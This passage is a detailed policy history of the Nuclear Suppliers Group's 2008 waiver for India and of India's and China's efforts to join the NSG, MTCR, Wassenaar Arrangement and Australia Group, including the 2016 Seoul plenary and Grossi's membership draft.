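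As with the nuclear group's amendments, outsiders can read the new entries but not learn who proposed them. Comparing the yearly statements reveals a little more. In 2023 the members adopted new controls on equipment for making certain electronic components. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) announced new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for producing metal powders used in 3D printing. For 2025 Kaifu listed updates, clarifications and removals, but nothing he described as a new control. He did not mention the deadlock over emerging technologies. As the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains, reports attributed the deadlock to Russia, and it led EU states to add their own chip entries.

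South Korea took over the chair in January 2026. The members planned to mark the group's thirtieth anniversary at their next plenary, in Vienna that December.

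## The 2008 waiver for India

Outreach lets excluded states ask about a group's rules but gives them no say in those rules. Nevertheless, on 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived one of its main rules for India, which was not a member. Any of the 45 members could have blocked the decision, and a few held out until the last morning.

The rule was the 1992 condition that a state without nuclear weapons must accept full-scope safeguards before members sell it Trigger List items. Although India had tested nuclear weapons, most recently in 1998, the group treated it as a state without them because the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967. The Carnegie Endowment's *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (2008) notes that the condition effectively cut off Pakistan and Israel too.

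### From Washington to Vienna, 2005–2008

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a new partnership. Bush promised to "work to achieve full civil nuclear energy cooperation with India" and to ask Congress to change American law (Kerr 2008, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*). India agreed to separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civil ones to inspectors. In March 2006 Singh named 14 power reactors for inspection. He excluded eight others and two fast breeder reactors, which produce more bomb-usable material than they burn.

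Congress passed the Hyde Act that December. It allowed the president to waive parts of American law for India if he certified that seven conditions had been met, including that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed by consensus to permit the trade. American companies therefore could not begin the trade until the group's 44 other member governments had consented.

Opposition at home then delayed Singh for more than a year. The communist parties that kept his coalition in power objected to closer ties with the United States, and the Hindu-nationalist BJP said the deal would cripple India's weapons programme. On 22 July 2008 he survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256. *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*, published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington organisation that campaigned against the deal, reports that the authorities released six lawmakers from jail to vote. The IAEA's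 board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August, and five days later the United States sent the suppliers a draft exemption.

On 15 July Pakistan complained in a letter to the IAEA's Director General that the board was about to approve an agreement without knowing which facilities it covered. India circulated a list of the facilities ten days later. The suppliers, who would decide on the trade itself, had no procedure requiring them to answer Pakistan.

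### An exemption drafted with its beneficiary

India, by contrast, had no vote but helped to write the text, negotiating both versions with the United States before members such as Ireland and New Zealand could read them. The two governments were exchanging drafts in July, according to the *Indian Express* report *Before NSG, US gives India waiver draft* (2008). They agreed on the revised version in late August after 24 hours of talks, as Varadarajan (2008) reported in *India, U.S. agree on amended NSG draft waiver*.

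The blog post *Comparison of the NSG drafts and what is it for India* (2008) reproduces the American drafts of March 2006 and August 2008. The table compares them with the adopted wording in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008).

| Point | March 2006 draft | Early August 2008 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to India's promises | Each supplier must be satisfied that India still keeps them | Members act "in view of" them | Policy is "based on" them, as India repeated them on 5 September |
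| Full-scope safeguards | Members keep striving for them | No mention | No mention |
| India's standing | A "contributing partner" | A "contributing partner" | Phrase removed |
| Enrichment and reprocessing exports | No separate provision | No separate provision | Existing guidelines on restraint apply |
| If India breaks a promise | No procedure | Members consult through regular channels | Members must meet if one of them thinks it necessary |
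| Future changes to the guidelines | No provision | Chair invites comments from all adherents | Chair consults India |

India gained the most between the first and second drafts of the waiver. Under the 2006 draft, every sale would have depended on the seller judging that India's conduct was still good. The United States dropped that test, and in August 2008 it also removed a reference to full-scope safeguards after India objected, according to domain-b's *US removes offending stipulation from exemption draft submitted to NSG* (2008).

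The change in the last row of the table also affected countries other than India. Under the early August draft, the chair would have reviewed proposed amendments with every adherent, "on a non-discriminatory basis", and asked for its comments. In the revised draft, the Americans and Indians confined the provision to India. Varadarajan's *New NSG draft has small but significant changes* (2008) rightly treats the loss of the non-discrimination wording as a setback for India, which had been promised a fuller consultation. The other adherents lost more, because the provision no longer covered them, and none of them had taken part in the drafting.

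### What the reluctant members wanted

The members first discussed the proposal in Vienna on 21 and 22 August. About 20 of them offered more than 50 amendments, according to Kessler's Washington Post report, *In Secret Letter, Tough* (2008). Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland pressed hardest. They wanted to end trade if India tested another weapon and to ban sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to India. Members also proposed a regular review of India's conduct and a requirement that India negotiate an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access.

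India's main objection was to the testing clause. After the 1974 explosion the United States had stopped supplying fuel for the American-built power station at Tarapur, and India had relied on France and Russia to keep it running. Indian negotiators wanted to invest billions of dollars in foreign reactors without risking another fuel cutoff. They also wanted to keep the option of testing if China or Pakistan resumed tests. Russia and France also opposed automatic termination, because they did not want a committee to force the decision on them.

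#### The Indian statement of 5 September

The August revision satisfied few of the critics. Acton, a physicist, compared the two versions word for word in Arms Control Wonk's *NSG Exemption (Take 2)* (2008). He thought them fairly similar and doubted the changes would be enough. When the members met again on 4 September, the first day went so badly that Indian officials outside the meeting talked of walking away.

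*Thirty words that saved the day* (Varadarajan 2008) gives an inside account of how the talks recovered. For at least a month, Germany had been urging India to restate its non-proliferation policy in writing, an idea that came from Viktor Elbling, the German official chairing the group. India feared that the suppliers would turn such a statement into a condition, so it first sent a letter to the German foreign minister, which was well received in Berlin. On 5 September Pranab Mukherjee, India's external affairs minister, issued a public statement addressing the members' concerns.

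Mukherjee promised little that was new. He repeated that India would continue its voluntary moratorium on testing, would not pass enrichment or reprocessing technology to states without it, and would negotiate an Additional Protocol. He added India's long-standing call to eliminate all nuclear weapons. One Indian official thought this call could be useful if a member later accused India of neglecting its promises, because India could ask why that member had not supported disarmament.

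The reluctant members welcomed the statement but still wanted the trade linked to the promises. The Norwegians and the Dutch, among others, suggested mentioning the statement in the sentence that introduces the exemption, and India agreed after some hesitation. Argentina and Brazil, which were defending their own access to enrichment technology, had the phrase "without prejudice to national positions thereon" added to the same sentence. The phrase pleased Indian officials, who thought it would help friendly members resist any later demand to cut off supplies.

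At two in the morning on 6 September, Austria, China, Ireland and New Zealand were still undecided. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had been calling foreign governments, and American diplomats made last-minute approaches. Bush reportedly spoke to President Hu Jintao of China. According to *NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava, 2008), the Chinese delegation stayed away from the final session, and the chair announced a consensus after three hours. One diplomat told Reuters that the announcement was met with "complete silence" and that many delegations had felt pressured by the Americans.

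Under the consensus rule, each member had a veto, so six mostly small countries could make the United States and India change the text. But none could use its veto without being blamed, alone or nearly alone, for wrecking a major American initiative, and in the end none did.

### The text of INFCIRC/734

The waiver is five paragraphs long. In the first, the members state their aims, which include the widest possible implementation of the NPT's "provisions and objectives". The American drafts had mentioned only the objectives. India accepted the addition, although the provisions distinguish between states with and without nuclear weapons and India rejects that distinction. The first paragraph has only one line on energy, in which the members "note the energy needs of India".

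In the second paragraph the members "have taken note" of steps that India has taken voluntarily:

- separating its civil facilities in phases and declaring them to the IAEA;
- concluding a safeguards agreement for them;
- committing to sign and adhere to an Additional Protocol for them;
- withholding enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lack it, and supporting efforts to limit its spread;
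- setting up effective national export controls;
- matching its control lists to the group's and committing to follow the guidelines;
- continuing its moratorium on testing, and being ready to work for a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons.

The American draft of March 2006 already contained nearly all of these promises, so the hard bargaining in Vienna produced no substantial new ones from India.

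Under paragraph 3, members "may" sell India Trigger List and dual-use items for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, despite the usual condition of full-scope safeguards. All the other guidelines still apply. No member has to sell anything, and Australia and Japan initially kept their own rules against supplying states without full-scope safeguards. Members settled the demand for a ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales by referring back to paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines, which called for restraint in sensitive exports to every buyer.

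At each plenary, members tell one another which transfers of nuclear material and equipment they have approved for India, instead of reviewing India's conduct. They are also invited to share their bilateral agreements with India. Outsiders do not receive the notifications or any summary of them.

Paragraph 3(e) of the waiver settled the dispute over testing. If India tests a weapon and a member such as New Zealand asks for a meeting, the members must meet, which was a gain for the critics over the August revision. They then follow paragraph 16 of the guidelines, which calls for an agreed response that "could include the termination of nuclear transfers". Agreement requires consensus, so a single member with reactors under construction in India could block a collective cut-off. Each government would then decide for itself. American law would stop American exports unless the president intervened,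 while a Russian or French company could continue.

(Readers of the Spanish edition of the circular, the IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 10 de septiembre de 2008* (2008), will find a reference here to paragraph 26, evidently a misprint.)

Under paragraph 4, the chair consults India about changes to the guidelines and how to apply them. India had wanted more, and the text referred to its "participation" in decisions on amendments until the last days, when the members changed the word to "consultations". India thus promised to follow rules that others could change after hearing its views. Even so, no other non-member has obtained as much from the group. Paragraph 5 asks the chair to send the statement to the IAEA for publication.

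#### Two readings of the same words

India and some members of the group interpreted the waiver differently. Mukherjee told reporters that India had received a "clean waiver", meaning one without conditions, according to the Indian embassy's text of his *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008). New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested, and Japan said that ending trade would be the "logical consequence" of a test. Ireland recorded its understanding that no member currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology.

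Kimball (2008), who led the Arms Control Association, argued from these declarations that most suppliers would end trade after a test "for all practical purposes". He may be right about what many governments would do, but the declarations are not part of the decision all the members adopted, and the phrase about national positions applies equally to New Zealand and to governments that disagree with it. India's claim is closer to the text about whether a test would automatically end supplies, but it is too strong if "clean" means that the members gave up the right to respond.

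### What outsiders knew, and when

The group itself told the public very little. After the August meeting, it issued one sentence saying that participants had "exchanged views in a constructive manner". After the September meeting, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) announced that the members had adopted the American proposal by consensus and would ask the IAEA to publish the result. The statement did not include the adopted text or mention the disagreements.

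Outsiders learned the rest from leaks. Diplomats told reporters about the amendments. The Arms Control Association obtained the revised draft on 3 September, a day before the meeting, and posted it with a critical note, Kimball's *Revised U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Is Inadequate* (2008). It posted the final text on the day of the decision. Even so, on 8 September the Indian Express printed the superseded draft by mistake, and India's foreign ministry had to correct the error. The IAEA circulated the official version on 17 September and a corrected English version, the *Communication dated 10 September 2008 received from the Permanent Mission of Germany* (2008), two days later. The members never published the amendments or a record of the debate.

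#### The State Department's answers

The US Congress made the most consequential disclosure. In October 2007 the House Committee on Foreign Affairs sent the State Department 45 questions about the bilateral agreement with India. The department replied on 16 January 2008 in a 26-page letter and asked the committee to keep it confidential, though it was not classified. Lewis (2008), in *State Department Answers on India*, cites Kessler's report that this was because the debate in India could have brought down Singh's government. Indian MPs therefore held their confidence vote in July without seeing how Washington understood the deal they were voting on.

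The committee's chairman, Howard Berman, released the letter on 2 September, two days before the Vienna meeting. *Nonproliferation Experts Analyze State Department Responses to Congressional Questions* (Squassoni, McGoldrick and Kimball 2008) quotes the main answers. If India tested a nuclear device, the United States could stop all cooperation immediately and ask for its exports back. American promises to help India secure fuel were "important Presidential commitments" to be honoured within American law, but were not meant to protect India from the consequences of a test. The United States did not plan to help India with enrichment or reprocessing.

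New Zealand and Ireland asked in Vienna why the group should accept weaker terms than the United States had set for itself. The question was a good one, since American officials were asking 44 governments to leave out of the waiver a condition that American law already contained, because India would not accept it from the group.

The letter also caused anger in India, but for a different reason. Varadarajan (2008), in *The Bush-Berman bombshell and the ghosts of Tarapur*, accused Washington of negotiating in bad faith, because the written agreement promised help against "any" disruption of fuel supplies, with no exception for nuclear tests. He advised India not to buy American reactors until the two governments had resolved the difference.

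Washington did not have to handle its answers this way. In 2006 Senator Richard Lugar sent the State Department 174 written questions about the same deal and posted the replies on his committee's website. He recalled this at the hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Agreement for Peaceful Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2009). Outsiders, including the Indian public, could learn more from legislators in one member state than from the group's own publications.

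### The case against the waiver

Critics' first objection was that the members had broken the NPT's bargain, which offers countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons and accepting inspectors. India had not joined the treaty, had kept its weapons and was still producing material for more. It now had access to the same fuel and reactors as countries that had accepted those terms, but could choose which of its plants inspectors visited. Its test moratorium was voluntary, whereas 179 other countries had signed the treaty banning tests. Countries that had accepted these obligations could fairly ask what they had gained if India could get the same trade without them.

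A second objection was that importing uranium could let India use more of its own for weapons. India mined too little to supply both its power stations and its weapons programme comfortably. Imported fuel could go only to the inspected reactors, but each tonne replaced a tonne of Indian uranium, which India could then use in plants closed to inspectors. Safeguards do not prevent this, because they follow the imported fuel. Critics expected Pakistan to respond by building more weapons.

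Some legal arguments against the waiver were stronger than others. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF 2008) claimed that international law had prohibited nuclear trade with India. This goes too far, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not law and Article III.2 of the NPT requires safeguards on the exported items, not on the buyer's whole programme. The League also cited Article I, which forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons. Whether that covers fuel for an inspected power station is disputed, and supporters of the deal in Congress maintained that it met American obligations under the treaty.

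The League's point about 1995 is harder to answer. The treaty's parties endorsed the full-scope condition that year, but 45 of them made an exception to it in 2008 without asking the others. The cartel charge includes this complaint about selective rules, which does not depend on whether the decision was legal.

Some American critics worried about trade as well as weapons. Berman warned that an exemption looser than American law would put American companies at a "severe competitive disadvantage", because an Indian nuclear test would stop their sales but not their rivals'.

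### The case for the waiver

Srivastava, of the University of Georgia, argued that critics were comparing the waiver with something unobtainable. He said India would not dismantle its weapons, and the NPT could not realistically be amended to admit it as a nuclear-weapon state. The choice was therefore between inspecting part of India's programme and continuing to inspect hardly any of it. The deal would place 14 of India's 22 power reactors and designated research facilities under permanent safeguards. India also promised to place all its future civil reactors under safeguards, and Srivastava expected about 90 per cent of its facilities to be under inspection eventually. India had meanwhile aligned its export controls with those of the nuclear and missile groups. Srivastava called these steps a net gain for non-proliferation, whatever one thought of the deal.

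The Indian government emphasised energy. Mukherjee described the decision as a landmark in India's search for energy security and a contribution to dealing with climate change. In his *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), Singh welcomed the end of the "technology denial regime". Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate hearing, offered a more political defence, saying the agreement was essentially about ending India's "sense of nuclear grievance" so that it could work with other powers as a near equal.

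The figure of 14 reactors overstates the gain, because six of them were already under safeguards through older arrangements. The 90 per cent forecast depends on India, which alone decides whether a new reactor is civil. The Arms Control Association thought an Additional Protocol would be largely symbolic in a country with a weapons programme outside inspection. The eight reactors that the waiver added are still a real gain for inspectors, one that the critics' preferred policy had not produced in the 16 years since 1992.

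### What followed

India kept its promises on safeguards. Its agreement with the IAEA entered into force in 2009, it had placed the 14 reactors under inspection by the end of 2014, and its Additional Protocol took effect that year. It has not conducted a nuclear test since 1998, so the members have never had to decide what paragraph 3(e) means in practice.

The waiver helped India's energy supply, but less than the speeches suggested. Russia, Kazakhstan, France and Canada sold India uranium, so reactors that had been running well below capacity for lack of fuel ran much closer to it. In September 2008 France hoped to build six new reactors in India and Russia four. Russia has kept building at Kudankulam, in southern India, but the French and American projects were still only plans in 2025, partly because a 2010 Indian law could make suppliers liable for accidents. Nuclear power still provides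 only about 3 per cent of India's electricity.

This record is also relevant to the complaint that supplier groups protect their members' trade. The members opened a large market to themselves, and India agreed to delay its contracts with France and Russia until Congress had approved the American agreement, which it did on 1 October 2008. But the United States, which did most to open the market, has sold India no reactors.

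Nobody outside the Indian government can say how much domestic uranium went to weapons because of the imports. India and Pakistan have both enlarged their arsenals since 2008, but both were already doing so.

#### The enrichment rule of 2011

In June 2011 the members rewrote their guideline on enrichment and reprocessing. Under the new version, suppliers should sell this technology only to buyers that, among other requirements, belong to the NPT and accept full-scope safeguards, and India does neither.

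India's external affairs minister, S. M. Krishna, protested in parliament that August. He said the 2008 exemption had given India a "special status", that the members had granted it fully aware that India had not signed the NPT, and that they had agreed to transfer all technologies consistent with their national laws. domain-b's *India expects NSG members to abide by 2008 clean waiver* (2011), which reports his statement, calls the group a "cartel".

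The text of the waiver gives him little support. Members "may" transfer technology under it, and sensitive exports "remain subject to" paragraphs 6 and 7. The members were already negotiating the change, and the proposal to require NPT membership was public, which weakens the argument an Indian lawyer could make that the waiver meant those paragraphs as they stood in 2008. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* reported soon after the vote that the United States had used the prospect of such a rule to persuade other countries not to insist on an explicit ban. Rice had also promised Berman that the rule would be her "highest priority" in the group, in return for a quick House vote.

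So critics of the 2008 waiver got part of what they wanted almost three years later, in a general rule that did not name India. India's right to be consulted did not prevent the rule. Krishna's complaint resembles those of other importing states, except that India had negotiated the text and could cite it.

#### Pakistan and China

Pakistan wanted an exemption like India's and did not get one. From 2009 it blocked talks at the Conference on Disarmament on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, and cited the India waiver among its reasons. India's readiness to work for that treaty was one of the promises that members had noted in 2008.

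China supplied the reactors that Pakistan could not buy elsewhere. When it joined the group in 2004, it had built one at Chashma and was building a second. After the waiver, it agreed to build two more there, arguing that the exception for older contracts covered them. It then built two much larger ones near Karachi, which began operating in 2021 and 2022, and started another at Chashma at the end of 2024.

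China did not ask the members for a second waiver to sell reactors to Pakistan, so they never voted on the sales. The trade goes back to the early 1990s, so the waiver for India cannot have started it. But the waiver probably made the trade harder to oppose, since the United States could no longer treat full-scope safeguards as a condition that applied to everyone. The reactors in Pakistan are under IAEA safeguards, as India's civil ones are. But India can choose among several suppliers with the group's consent, whereas Pakistan depends on China and its interpretation of an old contract.

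## Who was let in: India and China in the supplier groups

The 2008 waiver let India buy nuclear goods, but India also wanted a vote on the rules for selling them. According to SIPRI, this led India to plan to join all four supplier groups. It joined the MTCR in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, in 2018. It still does not belong to the nuclear group. China joined the nuclear group in 2004 but does not belong to the other three, so no group includes both countries.

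### What the groups ask of an applicant

All four groups publish what they look for in a candidate, and all four then require the consent of every member.

| Group | What members look for | Treaties | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Can supply listed items, follows the guidelines, has export controls in law, supports non-proliferation | NPT, a regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty or an equivalent | Applied 2016, no consensus | Joined 2004 |
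| MTCR | Would strengthen non-proliferation, shows lasting commitment to it, enforces export controls | None named | Applied 2015, joined 2016 | Applied 2004, no consensus |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Produces or exports arms or dual-use items, has fully effective export controls, follows the other groups' policies | NPT and the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons | Joined 2017 | Reportedly never applied |
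| Australia Group | Makes, exports or tranships listed items, controls all of them, punishes violations, can protect shared information | The biological and chemical weapons conventions | Joined 2018 | Not a member |

The Australia Group's membership page says that a candidate must meet every criterion, with no exceptions. In the other three groups, a candidate can miss a criterion and still get in. The nuclear group's members list factors that they "should" consider, "among others", and the MTCR describes what its partners "tend to consider". The WTO records that Wassenaar members take their factors into account "inter alia".

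A candidate can meet all the published criteria and still not be admitted. Australia Group members also consider whether they would be willing to share intelligence with the applicant, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*. An applicant can meet a published criterion by passing a law or signing a convention, but it has no comparable way to make forty governments trust it.

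The membership criteria partly explain which groups admitted India. India belongs to the biological and chemical weapons conventions, so it met the Australia Group's treaty test, and the MTCR's criteria name no treaty. But Wassenaar and the nuclear group both list the NPT among their criteria, and India has never signed it. Wassenaar's members admitted India anyway, while the nuclear group's members could not agree to do so.

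### India's three admissions

In 2008 India promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines, and the United States then worked to get it admitted. India applied in June 2015. Italy blocked the application at the plenary that October, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. The two countries were then in a dispute over two Italian marines accused of killing Indian fishermen, and press reports linked the dispute to Italy's objection. The second marine went home in May 2016, and India joined the MTCR the next month, though its missile programme and export controls had hardly changed since the plenary.

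The other two admissions went more smoothly. Wassenaar's members admitted India in December 2017, and the Australia Group admitted it the following month. WorldECR's *India joins the Australia Group* (2018) reports that the group's members had expressed "very strong support" for India at their plenary in June 2017. India is the newest member of both the MTCR and Wassenaar. The last country to join the MTCR before it was Bulgaria, in 2004.

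### China's seat and China's refusal

China had a better claim than India to join the nuclear group, because it belongs to the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state. After joining, it rewrote two of its export regulations to match the group's guidelines. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the changes made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports and introduced a catch-all clause. Members therefore got a major exporter to adopt their rules, although China kept supplying reactors to Pakistan.

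In the same year China applied to the MTCR and pledged to follow its guidelines. According to the Arms Control Association, members did not agree to admit it because they were concerned that Chinese entities were still supplying sensitive technology to countries developing ballistic missiles, such as North Korea. That explanation fits the regime's published interest in whether a candidate enforces its controls as well as having them on paper. Pakistan has never applied to the MTCR, and its officials say it will when "the time is right", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

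China's prospects in Wassenaar are harder to judge because it has reportedly never applied. William Reinsch, the American official at the 2000 Senate hearing, also said that some members wanted China to join, but that it first had to make progress in meeting international norms on arms sales. A diplomatic source told the South China Morning Post, in an article The Star republished in 2026, that members would treat a Chinese application like any other and might have "different views" on it. The Post also reported that admission would look like a major political victory for Beijing, which the United States and Japan might oppose. Better export controls could answer Reinsch's objection, but they would not address opposition to a political victory for Beijing.

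### The American paper of 2011

President Obama announced during a visit to India in November 2010 that the United States wanted India in the groups. The United States then led a "structured dialogue" among the nuclear suppliers and expected them to agree to admit India within a few years, according to Nuclear Intelligence Weekly's *India's Quest for NSG Membership* (2016).

Before the June 2011 plenary in the Netherlands, the Americans sent the other members a confidential "food for thought" paper. The Hindu's *It is sure India will place more facilities under IAEA safeguards* described the paper's two options. Members could rewrite the factors for admission so that they "accurately describe India's position". Or they could keep the factors but recognise that none was compulsory, since the group's joining procedure "does not require that a candidate meet all of the stated criteria". They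 could then admit India by consensus because of its behaviour and support for non-proliferation.

The second option was a sound reading of the text, since the members have always described these points as matters to consider. The paper also tried to reassure governments that feared similar applications would follow. Biswas, an Indian analyst, quotes its statement that admitting one country "does not set precedent for others". This meant that Pakistan and Israel, the other two states that never signed the NPT, could do everything India had done and still have no claim to the same result.

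Critics wanted one standard for India, Pakistan and Israel. Goldschmidt and Dalton (2011) argued that each should meet objective non-proliferation criteria to show that it was "like-minded". The Carnegie Endowment (2011) accepted that the 2008 waiver had already done damage, but thought that well-chosen criteria could repair some of it by bringing India closer to the obligations of NPT parties.

India also had a partial precedent in France, which helped to found the group while refusing to sign the NPT. But the members adopted their joining procedure only in 1993, at Lucerne, according to NTI, and France had joined the treaty by then. The other suppliers also could not do without France, whereas few governments in 2011 thought that nuclear controls would fail unless India had a vote.

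### Seoul, June 2016

India and Pakistan each waited until they were about to apply for membership before formally declaring that they would adhere to the group's guidelines. India wrote to the IAEA to say so on 9 May 2016 and applied three days later. Pakistan sent its own letter on 18 May and applied the next day, after learning of India's application, according to IDSA (2016), a defence research institute in New Delhi.

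The American and Indian governments lobbied hard before the plenary in Seoul. *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* (Kimball, 2016) reported that the meeting ended on 24 June without consensus. India's spokesman, Vikas Swarup, said that day that India "was not of course in the room" but had heard about the meeting from "friends and well-wishers". They had told it that members discussed future participation for three hours, and that most of those who spoke supported India, despite procedural hurdles "persistently raised by one country" (*Early decision on India's entry remains in larger global interest*, The Hindu, 2016).

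Swarup meant China. Hua Chunying, a Chinese spokeswoman, replied that applications from outside the NPT had not been on the agenda and that members were still divided about them, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership*. The two accounts are compatible, since members could have spent three hours on the general question while China objected to treating it as a debate about India. India's foreign ministry also said that members had discussed India's membership at every plenary since 2011, according to Firstpost's *India's NSG bid*.

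China was not alone. Sodhi, writing in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, named Turkey, New Zealand, Austria and Brazil as having reservations, and said that Switzerland had reversed its earlier support. The Wire's *India Stumbles at NSG Door, Blames ‘One Country’ for Tripping It Up* likewise reported that several members besides China insisted on the NPT. All five governments Sodhi named belong to the MTCR, which admitted India the same month, so they were evidently willing to sit with India in a supplier group but had difficulty admitting it to a nuclear group whose rules rest on a treaty India rejects.

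China's opposition also made it easier for these smaller states to keep their reservations. In 2008 the last objectors dropped their objections rather than take the blame for stopping the waiver, but in Seoul China was willing to take the blame.

### China's general rule and Grossi's draft

The plenary asked members to keep discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the NPT, and they met in Vienna on 11 November 2016 to do so. *NSG Launches Two-Step Intergovernmental Process* (2016), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, set out the process Beijing wanted, in which members would first agree on a formula for all non-NPT states and only then consider particular countries. Beijing wanted the formula to be non-discriminatory, leave the NPT's authority intact and respect customary international law.

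A general rule for admission, rather than a favour, is on its face what importing states have long asked for. It also suited China as an ally of Pakistan. A formula loose enough for Pakistan to meet would alarm the NPT's defenders, and one that satisfied them would probably be too strict for India. China could therefore support the process and expect it to last for years. *India, the NSG, and the Chinese Impasse* (2016), published by the Indian institute IDSA, doubts Beijing's arguments and notes that China also claimed Indian membership would upset the strategic balance in South Asia.

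Other members wanted a tougher formula. Several suggested requiring applicants to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016). Every member of the group had signed it, but India and Pakistan had not.

Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group until the Seoul plenary and now heads the IAEA, was consulting the members on its behalf. On 6 December he sent them a draft note for applicants outside the NPT and gave them six days to comment. The Arms Control Association obtained the text and published its nine points in the Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation*. An applicant would:

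- separate its present and future civil nuclear facilities clearly from the rest;
- declare all the civil ones to the IAEA;
- have a safeguards agreement for them, including future facilities that it and the IAEA agree are eligible;
- have an Additional Protocol for them;
- keep imported items, and anything derived from them, out of uninspected facilities;
- commit itself not to conduct any nuclear explosive test;
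- describe its plans and policies in support of the test-ban treaty;
- work towards eliminating nuclear weapons and promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy;
- join a consensus of all the other members on any other application from outside the NPT.

If India entered first, the consensus rule would let it keep Pakistan out for good. The last point of the draft would have prevented India from doing so on its own, but Pakistan would still have had to persuade the other 48 members.

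The Arms Control Association said that the formula asked nothing of India beyond its promises of 2008, which is nearly right. India already had the separation plan, the safeguards agreement and the protocol, and the draft asked it only to describe its policy on the test-ban treaty, not to sign it. The pledge about other applicants was new, and a flat commitment not to test goes somewhat further than a voluntary moratorium. If a member did test, the others would consult and could suspend trade or end its membership. Neither penalty would be automatic, and under the consensus rule the member that had tested might be able to block its own expulsion.

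#### Pakistan's objection

Pakistan's foreign ministry said on 28 December that nobody had shared the document with it. Relying on press reports, it called the criteria "clearly discriminatory" because they seemed to turn India's 2008 exemption into a general test, according to Arms Control Today's *Export Group Mulls Membership Terms* (2017). *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a commentary in the Pakistani newspaper The News, had similarly argued earlier that year that criteria written with one state in mind are only conditions for that state.

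Pakistan had a more practical reason to object. Membership would not exempt it from the full-scope safeguards condition, because the guidelines also apply to sales between members. Even if it met all nine points, it would need a waiver before other members could sell it reactors or fuel. India already had a waiver, so a seat would mainly give it a vote, and with it the power to block rules like the one on enrichment that it protested in 2011.

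#### Where the applications stand

The members met in mid-December 2016 and did not adopt the draft. Nearly ten years later, neither country is a member. In a description of the group that the IAEA published in May 2026, the members still list the NPT or an equivalent treaty among the factors for admission and describe no separate route for states outside it. They say the group "remains open to admitting further supplier countries". The newest of the 48 members is Serbia, which joined in 2013, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list.

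The United States repeated its support for India's entry in a joint statement in 2023. Batool, a researcher at an institute in Islamabad, reports in *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*, written as the group turned fifty, that China remains opposed, although Indian media suggested in 2022 that it was changing its position. Batool blames the closed meetings for such stories. Indian and Pakistani outlets regularly announce an imminent entry or a threatened veto, and readers have no official account to check them against.

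### Conduct, weight and the veto

Supporters of India's admission say that the groups reward good conduct. Thomas Shannon, a senior American diplomat, said in New Delhi days after the Seoul meeting that India's entry into the MTCR showed it to be "a responsible and important player in non-proliferation" (reported in India Strategic's *India Blames China for No Entry to NSG at Seoul, Looks Ahead*). The argument has some merit. India had brought its controls into line with the groups' lists before it joined them, and members reportedly refused China in 2004 because of what Chinese companies had sold. Pakistan's past illicit nuclear transfers also still affect how some members see it, as Batool concedes.

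But conduct can't explain the timing or the pattern. India's behaviour was much the same in October 2015, when Italy blocked it from joining the MTCR, as in June 2016, when the MTCR let it in. The nuclear group, meeting in Seoul that same month, did not admit India. China joined the nuclear group in the same year that the MTCR kept it out over worries about its exports, though the two groups had mostly the same members.

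The rival explanation is that strategic weight decides who gets in. Washington's long campaign for India is hard to explain by export controls alone, and smaller states with clean records have had no such sponsor. The commentary in The News attributes the 2008 waiver mainly to American commercial and geopolitical interests. But strategic weight has not been enough either. China, the world's largest exporter of goods, remains outside three groups, and India remains outside one despite American backing. Strategic weight seems to attract a powerful sponsor and sometimes a powerful opponent. Under the consensus rule, one member's opposition is enough to keep a candidate out, so India was admitted to the three groups where China has no vote.

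This gives the members a reason to be careful about whom they admit, apart from anything the candidate has done. When the nuclear suppliers admitted China in 2004, they gained a major exporter that adopted their rules, but they also gave it the veto that it used to hold up India's application twelve years later. Keeping China out would have left a large reactor builder with no commitment to full-scope safeguards, which was arguably worse. India, by contrast, already follows the guidelines from outside, so admitting it would add little restraint and one more veto. The main argument for admitting India is that a country of its size will not follow other countries' rules indefinitely without a say in them.

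One solution would be to stop requiring unanimity. A set of proposals published by the Arms Control Association suggests letting a majority or two-thirds of the missile regime's members settle procedural questions, and lists admission among the decisions that one state can now hold up. The members would presumably have to agree to that change unanimously. An outvoted government could also stop applying the guidelines, which are not legally binding, and this is a good reason for informal groups to require consensus.

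### What a failed applicant hears

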